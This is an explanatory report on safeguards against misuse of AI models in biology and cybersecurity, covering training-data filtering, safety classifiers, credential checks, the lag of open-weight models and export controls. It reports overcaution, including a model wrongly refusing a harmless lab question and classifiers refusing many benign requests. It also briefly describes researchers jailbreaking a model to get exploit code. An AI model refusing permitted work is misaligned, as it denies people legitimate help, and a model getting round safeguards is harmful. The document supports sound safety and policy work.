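Channeling works best when a supervisor can tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. With a general-purpose model, the request alone is often not enough to tell them apart. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Both a vaccine designer and someone who wanted a virus to escape the immune system would need to know this. Requests to find flaws in software pose the same problem.

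A safeguard that relies only on a request's wording can therefore refuse an honest user or help a dishonest one. Wrongful refusals are easier to observe. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes a harmless question about how a detergent-like chemical breaks open human cells. Laboratories use the chemical to clear human DNA from a patient's sample before looking for microbes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor and four open-weight models answered. This was only one question, but the refusal was plainly a mistake.

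Developers can try to separate uses when they choose the training data, when a request arrives, or when they decide who gets access.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model can't simply recall a dangerous fact it never learned, so developers can try leaving such facts out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by frontier standards.

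The filter first checked each document against a list of suspicious terms. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms, more than 90 percent of the total, stayed in the training data. The strict version of the filter discarded all the others. A gentler version, used only in the last phase of training, passed them to a small AI classifier, which approved about half. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

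The researchers tested what the models had learned with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

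The filtering was also hard to undo. When the researchers retrained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed, the models still substantially resisted relearning it. They withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly weakened one of the best of those later safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge. Adding false information about biological threats to the training data brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

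Igor Shilov and colleagues tried a different method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They kept the unwanted material in the training data but steered what the model learned from it into a particular set of weights, which they then deleted. They tested this by removing biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as much retraining as it did when a standard method had been used to make the model forget it after training.

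Removing dangerous knowledge from a model has two serious limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied through, for example, a search tool, and none of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information. Filtering also denies the knowledge to vaccine researchers as well as attackers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers of hosted models could keep the sensitive material in a separate database that the model consults only for trusted users.

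It is unclear how well these results apply to frontier models, which might infer some of the missing facts from general biology. Filtering also looks less promising for software security, where the skill of finding flaws is hard to separate from the skill of fixing them.

### Checking each request

A safety classifier is meant to block dangerous uses of a model's knowledge while leaving that knowledge intact. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company uses classifiers for software security. Smaller AI systems check both the user's request and the model's output. If they detect a potentially harmful task, they block Fable 5 from answering, and an older model, Opus 4.8, responds instead.

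Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the boundary is likely to reach only material from the margin, while the most dangerous help stays blocked. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it made the margin much wider than for any earlier model.

Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Their report prompted the government's June order. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the failure lay within the safety margin. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases,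 but the classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

The 99 percent figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would perform against a new one. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It has proposed grading each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. This would let a company treat a minor lapse differently from an emergency.

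Even an accurate classifier will mostly block harmless requests if misuse is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that the classifier blocks 99 percent of these and 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. The second figure is roughly the rate of wrongful refusals that Wybitul cites for an earlier Anthropic system. For every million requests, the classifier would block 99 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones.

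*harmful requests blocked = 0.99 × 100 = 99*

*harmless requests blocked = 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000*

The classifier would block about 50 harmless requests for every harmful one. That may be justified to prevent a pandemic, but not to withhold routine help that any other model would give.

Anthropic later narrowed its restrictions to uses closer to the harm. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a newer version that is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to develop ways to exploit them. Users of the company's coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session. The classifiers still redirect penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, because it can look just like a real attack.

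### How much do models help novices in the laboratory?

In biology, how wide the safety margin should be depends on how much a model would help someone do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public randomized trial on this question. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers off.

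For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a kind that researchers use in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without models (6.6 percent). At growing cells, 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, but chance could explain the difference. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

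So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have cut people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. The models helped participants get further through the procedures, though most did not finish.

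*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to challenge the common interpretation of the trial as evidence that hands-on skill is the main barrier. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method on a computer before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group who requested the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most had failed in the laboratory work. The new analysis found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate for the laboratory work was therefore up to 41 percent, about twice what the original count implied.

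The earlier models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41 percent figure may be too high, since people who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the reanalysis is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as a lasting limit.

Models help much more with work on a computer than with physical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work despite the models' safeguards. Models thus seem to make planning much easier, but physical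 work remains a barrier of uncertain size.

### Narrowing the biology safeguards

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its own tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it chose broad blocking over delaying the release by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why the company found a narrower line hard to draw. Research on toxins can also lead to medicines. For example, scientists developed captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

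On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a more precise classifier. The company had rewritten the rules that define forbidden content, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In testing, the system diverted about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People could now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or laboratory results, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

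The revision therefore separated medicine and education from research, which is easier than separating good research from bad. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) provides an outside measure of both kinds of error. Biologists wrote 542 test questions, some hazardous and others harmless or close to the boundary. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, asks the same questions repeatedly because developers keep changing their safeguards. Its results for Opus 5.5 and for xAI's Grok 4.7 show how differently companies balance the two errors:

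| Model and date | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless or borderline questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October 2026 | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November 2026 | About 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early November 2026 | About 80% | 97–99% |

After one week, Opus 5.5 answered many more harmless questions and still refused almost the same number of hazardous ones. At least some of the earlier refusals of harmless questions were therefore due to an imprecise classifier and weren't necessary for safety. Most users would see fewer wrongful refusals than the table shows, because the test concentrates on difficult biology.

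SecureBio's hazardous category also includes subjects that it thinks verified researchers should be able to discuss. A model that scored perfectly by the standard for the general public would therefore still block some legitimate scientists, and interpreting the questions better would not fix this.

### Checking who is asking

Wybitul proposes sorting sensitive knowledge by risk and requiring stronger credentials for riskier material. Basic biology would stay open to everyone. A moderately risky laboratory protocol might require an identity check, which costs less than $2 per user, while the question about viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. When the model produced an answer in a restricted category, the system would check whether the user had the required credential. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention offer some precedent for this kind of sorting.

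The proposal is most convincing for requests that a provider would otherwise refuse. An honest user can accept the refusal, as now, or prove who they are and get an answer. Requiring credentials for knowledge that is currently open is harder to justify. Wybitul estimates that checking everyone who asks about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries, but that average is a little misleading because nearly all of the burden would fall on biologists.

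A more ambitious version would store each sensitive field's knowledge in a separate part of the model, called an expert module. If a question activated the virology module, an outside mechanism would check whether the user was authorized and, if not, stop the model. In principle this would be more reliable than having a weaker classifier judge a stronger model's answers, because the model could not use the restricted knowledge without activating the module. Wybitul had not tested the idea. Shilov's experiment suggests that developers can concentrate knowledge in one part of a small model, but that is still far from a working access system.

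Companies have started with a simpler approach, which is to vet users. Anthropic offers vetted security staff and life scientists Mythos 5.1, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but has fewer restrictions on their professional work. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how OpenAI gives vetted developers and US government partners access to its biology model, GPT-Rosalind.

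Credentials show a person's identity and training, but not their intentions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five biology cases in which the company banned accounts. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. One used Opus 5 to draft a grant application about how the virus family that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the stated goal was to weaken a virus, but the findings could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

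The Soviet Biopreparat program is an even harder case for credential checks. According to Anthropic, most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. They would have passed a check of their qualifications, and they could have honestly given a wrong account of what their work was for.

Identity checks still deter some people and help investigators trace users later, much as pharmacists' records of pseudoephedrine sales do. But they link people's names to their questions, creating a risk of surveillance, and may exclude qualified scientists whose countries don't issue the right certificates. Wybitul suggests strict privacy rules, and manual approval for such scientists.

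Checks on requests can also limit harm when the user's purpose is unclear. In another of Anthropic's cases, a scientist spent weeks planning research on dangerous bird flu. Classifiers on the company's stronger models blocked the work, so the scientist used only its weakest models. Anthropic judged that the weakest models had mainly provided clerical help with data analysis and study design. That is the company's own assessment, but it suggests that a safeguard can be worthwhile even if it only makes the help a user can get less useful.

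### Could regulators approve models as they approve drugs?

Drug regulators also have to separate good uses from bad ones, and they do it partly by approving a medicine for a stated use. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine whether frontier models could go through a similar system, in which a company must run certain experiments before the government decides whether to license its product.

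Carpenter and Ezell find that a simple copy of drug approval would suit AI poorly. The product is hard to define because developers and customers can alter a model or combine it with other software. Many of the possible harms are too uncertain to estimate, and some could spread to people who never used the model. Responsibility is also divided among the companies that build, adapt and deploy it. Carpenter and Ezell still expect that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make approval more workable.

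The greatest difficulty is probably that a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, so no trial could cover everything its users might ask. Drug law allows doctors to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but most people who use a model have no gatekeeper like a doctor.

A regulator could instead test for particular harms, such as whether a model helps novices make a virus. The trial by Hong and colleagues shows that this is possible but slow. They published their results six months after the laboratory work ended, and by November 2026 newer models no longer made some of the mistakes that may have held participants back. A drug trial stays relevant for much longer because the drug's active ingredient doesn't change after approval.

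A model's safeguards can change even faster than the model itself. SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 46 percent of hazardous biology questions in one test and 74 percent in a later one. An approval based on the first result would soon have been out of date, so regular inspection would work better than a single decision before release. In June 2026 Anthropic offered to give the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to submit new safeguards for independent testing.

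The AI Now Institute, a research organization often critical of the AI industry, drew a more favorable lesson in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It argued that drug approval is valuable partly because it makes companies produce information that nobody would otherwise have. This benefit doesn't depend on a complete list of uses. Approval could also work better for a narrower service, such as a biology model for vetted laboratories, because the regulator would know who the users were and what they wanted to do.

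### From hosted models to public weights

The provider of a hosted model can combine all these methods and correct its mistakes. Anthropic, for example, retrained its cybersecurity classifier in about two weeks and relaxed its biology safeguards within two months of Fable 5's release. Such a provider can now distinguish fairly well between a patient's question about symptoms and a request for help with a highly dangerous pathogen, but it can't reliably distinguish between two virologists who ask for the same help with different intentions. For them it has to rely on credentials and watch for suspicious patterns over time, and it will still make some mistakes.

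Most of this protection disappears when a developer releases a model's weights, because the classifiers and identity checks run on the provider's servers. Filtering the training data is the main safeguard that stays with the model, and the developer has to get it right before release.

Even good filtering is less useful in this setting. O'Brien and colleagues' plan to reserve sensitive information for trusted users depends on a provider controlling access to that information. Anyone running a filtered model privately can supply the missing information if they can find it, or retrain the model for longer than the researchers did. Filtering would still make misuse harder, particularly for people with little expertise, who may not know what information is missing.

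Open-weight models also limit what a hosted model's refusals can achieve. In bede.im's test, one open-weight model completely and accurately answered the question that Opus 5.5 had refused, for five cents. That helped the scientist who asked, but the same model would be just as available to someone with a harmful purpose. A hosted model's safeguards therefore mainly restrict access to abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

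## Is there still a chokepoint once an AI capability exists?

Reaching a new level of AI ability takes so many specialized chips that few companies can do it, and a government can find and regulate those companies. Matching that level a year or two later takes far fewer chips, and anyone can download published weights. AI therefore has a chokepoint, but it mainly determines who gets a new capability first and how long they have it to themselves.

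### Why frontier training has a chokepoint

A single chip would need thousands of years to train a frontier model, so developers divide the work among many chips. Because these chips must exchange results constantly, they usually sit together in data centers. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that these clusters may contain hundreds of thousands of leading-edge chips.

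Few companies make such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced designs, and TSMC relies on printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A large cluster can also use as much electricity as a city, so it is hard to hide.

Chips are still a weaker chokepoint than uranium. A company can rent them from a data center in another country without importing any. A government can also know where every chip is without knowing what customers are running on them.

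### How copying gets cheaper

Later developers have better training methods and can read published research about what worked. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The plausible range was 5 to 14 months. If the halving time is *h* months, the cost of repeating an achievement after *t* months is:

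*cost = starting cost ÷ 2<sup>t/h</sup>*

For a capability that first cost $100 million in computing (an invented figure), and with chip prices held constant, this gives:

| Time since the first model | Halving every 5 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $19 million | $35 million | $55 million |
| 2 years | $3.6 million | $12.5 million | $30 million |
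| 4 years | $0.13 million | $1.6 million | $9.3 million |

The estimate is based on how well older models predict text, so the current rate for a skill such as finding software flaws could be quite different. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a capability that only a rich company can afford becomes affordable to a mid-sized one in four years.

Prices in 2026 show a similar pattern. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models on an index of general ability. In August, an open-weight model scored two points below Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June, at 30 percent of the price for the same amount of text. Prices include each company's profit margin, so they are only indirect evidence about the cost of training.

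Distillation is a faster route, in which a developer trains its own model to reproduce a strong model's answers to many questions. The new model learns from finished solutions and skips much of the trial and error that produced them. In 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 to train a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Later that year, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al.) found that such models copied a strong model's style much better than its knowledge. Distillation thus seems to help most when the developer already has a good model. The provider of a hosted model can ban accounts that seem to be harvesting answers, but it can't stop selling answers altogether.

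Published weights make even distillation unnecessary. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, but a user can rent these by the hour.

### Nonproliferation or adaptation?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue for keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and criminals. They call this nonproliferation, after the nuclear policy, and propose three kinds of measure:

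- Compute security: governments track advanced chips and restrict who gets them.
- Information security: developers protect the weights of dangerous models from theft and don't publish them.
- Model safeguards: developers make models less likely to help with an attack.

The case for this rests on how much damage a single attack could do. Advanced models may soon make it much easier to engineer a pathogen or disable a power grid. Some people would certainly try, and no country can reliably stop them yet. If one successful attack could kill thousands or millions, a policy that stops most attempts isn't good enough.

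Toner accepts all of these premises but rejects the conclusion. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which apply to whatever model is strongest, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, which apply to one level of ability however cheap it becomes. The ability to help a novice make smallpox is just as dangerous when it runs on a laptop as it was when it needed a world-class cluster, and she writes that this shift often takes only a couple of years.

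She illustrates the problem by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Permanent nonproliferation for AI would likewise require more and more surveillance while becoming less effective.

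Toner also faults supporters of open models who stop at this point, since showing that a ban would fail does nothing about the attacks. She proposes using the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer:

*adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date when the danger could be clearly foreseen*

During the buffer, governments and companies would prepare for attackers who have the capability. Her examples include helping power and water companies rework their security, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch. Delaying open releases can lengthen the buffer, and so can testing models so that the warning comes sooner.

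This is compatible with some of what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want. Toner supports the current practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. She thinks export controls on chips can't stop someone with eight chips in a basement, but could realistically limit how many organizations can train frontier models. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against loss of control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

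She grants that her strategy could fail even against misuse. Several dangers might arrive at once, or a new technique might suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking. Critical services might be too hard to fix in time.

Advocates of nonproliferation and adaptation disagree less in practice than their positions suggest. Toner has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two, which she would also support. The remaining dispute is about the period after that, when nonproliferation depends on surveillance that few democracies would accept and the defenses needed for adaptation may not be ready.

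DNA screening suggests that readiness is a serious problem. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The US screening policy will not take full effect until October 2027, more than two and a half years after that warning. The early warning made the buffer fairly long, but the government used much of it to write the rules.

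Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) put even more emphasis on resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call it the most neglected defense against AI risks and urge governments to reform their institutions. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will spread only as fast as people and organizations change. That is reassuring about some dangers, since a new capability doesn't transform the world overnight, but it also means that hospitals and water companies may adapt more slowly than a small criminal group, which has fewer procedures to change.

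The nuclear record doesn't settle the dispute, because the cost of producing a bomb's worth of uranium or plutonium never fell the way the cost of a given AI capability has. Toner is probably right about the long run. For the next year or two, delay and stronger defenses are both useful, and the argument for delay is strongest where someone is building those defenses.

### How long is the buffer?

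The time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one gives a rough measure of the second half of the buffer, from a capability's release to its wide availability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since the closed frontier had the score that an open-weight model has now. Other estimates use different methods:

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
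| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | China's Kimi K3.1 Pro with earlier closed models | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | The American model Amazon Ergo with earlier closed models | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, cited by Mozilla, September 2026 | Average gap on a general index | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

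The most important difference is that Raschka measures general performance, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by the research group Epoch AI, covers only cybersecurity. A model can do well overall and still be weak in one field, so the cybersecurity figure is the better guide for a government worried about hacking. By that figure, defenders have roughly twice as long.

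Some of the numbers are for a single day and others are averages over many releases. On 1 September the best open-weight model was five points behind on Epoch's general index. The average gap was eight points, or about four months, and at that rate five points would be about two and a half months. The gap widens when a company releases a strong closed model and shrinks when an open one catches up, so an estimate made a few weeks later can be quite different.

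*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) warns against judging every model by one set of tests, because each test reflects the era in which it was made. Once two models answer nearly every question on an old test correctly, it can no longer show which is better.

Safeguards may distort the comparison too. Mozilla's index scores Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol as customers receive them, including the fallback to a weaker model when a safeguard is triggered. An open-weight model might therefore seem to have caught up on sensitive questions only because a weaker model answered them in place of the closed one. Public comparisons also cannot include models that companies have built but not released, so developers often know about a dangerous ability earlier than these figures suggest.

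Mozilla's own estimate raises the possibility that the gap will disappear. It uses data from METR, an independent evaluator, on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the work would take a person. Mozilla finds that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If both rates continued:

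*time to catch up = 0.8 ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months*

This should not be taken as a forecast, because it extrapolates from few models and comes from Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI. Open-weight developers also advance partly by learning from closed models, which gets harder as they catch up.

A buffer of three to seven months is too short for most of the defenses on Toner's list. A software company can fix known flaws in that time, but a water company can't replace its control systems, and nobody can develop a universal flu vaccine. For projects like these, nearly all of the lead time has to come from forecasting.

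### The American rule on rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data center elsewhere. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

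Some news coverage, including Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the rule as covering data centers in embargoed countries. Its text applies to data centers "wherever located," so the customer's nationality matters and the building's address does not. The rule has several other parts:

- A data center that starts supplying such customers after it has received its chips also needs a license. Those already doing so have 90 days to get one, which runs to about mid-February 2027.
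- Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a license, because the department sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert the chips. American-owned companies are exempt if they file reports.
- Chip factories and packaging companies face stricter checks when they export advanced chips for designers in restricted countries.
- Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

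The department issued it as an interim final rule, effective on publication, with public comments to follow. Publication was scheduled for 19 November. The department also formally withdrew a January 2025 regulation that had never been enforced. That regulation would have required licenses for chips worldwide and for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights.

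In Toner's terms, the new rule suits a frontier target because it concentrates on the few customers who need a great deal of computing power. It does not restrict someone who rents a handful of chips to run a model that is already public, and it could hardly do so without monitoring every small customer of every data center.

Enforcement depends on data centers knowing who their customers are, but a restricted company could rent computing power through a subsidiary or a front company with hidden owners. Physical smuggling is also a problem. Johnson mentions reports that some of the Nvidia chips in $12 billion of deals with the company Megaspeed may have reached China. The government can threaten to stop future chip deliveries to a data center that cheats, much as nuclear suppliers could withhold fuel. But China is developing its own chips, so this leverage will probably weaken.

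After four years of chip controls, a Chinese model was only about three months behind the frontier. This suggests that even a well-enforced rule will more often delay competitors by months than by years. It doesn't prove the controls were useless, since the gap might have been smaller without them, and rented chips may have weakened their effect.

### China's draft list and its registration duty

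China began to treat its own AI models as a strategic export in 2026. At a conference that July, Xi Jinping called for open-source development and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wanted both but had not yet decided how to balance them.

Its ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed an answer on 16 October, in Announcement No. 48. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), imposes a duty that took effect immediately and includes a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

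The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies, among them AI that generates and mutates malicious code. The other 26, including AI that helps find software flaws, would need a license. Most entries have specific technical thresholds, according to a ministry spokesperson, and the ministry would remove technologies from the list as they became outdated. How a restricted model reaches foreign users would also make a difference, as the ministry explained to Xinhua, the state news agency:

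| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a connection to the developer's servers | Does not count as exporting the model |
| On a foreign customer's own servers | Needs an export license |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Can get an automatic license |
| As newly published weights | Gets an automatic license |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

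The ministry says an automatic license would mean approval more or less on filing. The draft is therefore strictest about private transfers of weights and fairly relaxed about open release. This makes little sense as protection against misuse, because an open release puts the weights in far more hands. It fits better with wanting Chinese models to spread worldwide while valuable unpublished technology stays at home. The ministry said it was not targeting any country, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) linked the proposal to China's competition with Washington.

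The duty to register began on 16 October and lasts until the revised list takes effect. Before transferring a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there, a company must tell the commerce ministry who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete. The announcement sets out no approval step, though a Chinese company would be unlikely to go ahead if the ministry objected.

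Registration has not yet slowed the industry noticeably. On 23 October the AI company MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of several current and forthcoming models, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. An account linked to state television said that companies could continue with their commercial plans (Stan 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). On 3 December, more than two weeks after the comment period closed, the strongest model with downloadable weights was still Chinese.

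Even so, registration gives Beijing advance notice of major releases. If it later decided that a model was too dangerous to publish, it would already have a procedure for blocking the release.

### Where controls can still reach open-weight models

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints." The American and Chinese rules apply before publication, to the chips needed for training and to the developer's decision to release. Few organizations can train a model near the frontier, so a government could realistically require each one to test its models before releasing the weights.

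An American rule of this kind would miss most of the strongest open-weight models, which come from China. The US system for reviewing frontier models exempts open-weight ones, and an article in Tech Policy Press argues that this defeats the purpose of review, since people can download a model that would have failed. The article also quotes the usual objection, from the reporter Tony Peng, that weights spread around the world in minutes and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. This is a strong objection to banning models that are already public, but a much weaker one to testing models before release, which would work if the United States and China both required it.

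Once a model's weights are published, the remaining chokepoint is the companies that host open-weight models for customers who lack their own servers. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It was also considering putting Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, on a trade blacklist. More than 230 technology companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions. By September, Washington had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

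Without banning open-weight models, rules could require hosts to run safety classifiers on them and close the accounts of people who misuse them, as providers of closed models do. This would restore some protection against unskilled attackers, who are more likely to rent a ready-made service than to set up their own servers. Skilled attackers could still run the models themselves, and liability strict enough to drive hosts out of the business would mostly harm their honest customers.

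## Has reserving the strongest models for defenders worked?

A lead of a few months helps defenders only if they get a new capability first and use it to fix weaknesses. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give software defenders this advantage through Project Glasswing, withholding its strongest model from the public and offering it to organizations that maintain important software. In its first seven months the program found far more flaws than people could fix, and nobody knows how many attacks it prevented.

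### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), describes Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Within weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic attributed this ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning.

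The company expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and thought no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It intended Glasswing to give defenders a head start, or what Toner would call an adaptation buffer.

Eleven outside partners joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million in cash to groups that support the security of open-source software.

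On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they brought in industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. After the release, the program mainly reserved for defenders the security abilities that Fable 5's classifiers blocked.

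### How many flaws the program found and fixed

Partners searched their own software, and most of what they found is not public. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

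By July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That extrapolation is shaky because partners with impressive results may have been more willing to answer. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the partners disclosed how many vulnerabilities they had patched, so there is no repair total to compare with the 129,000 found.

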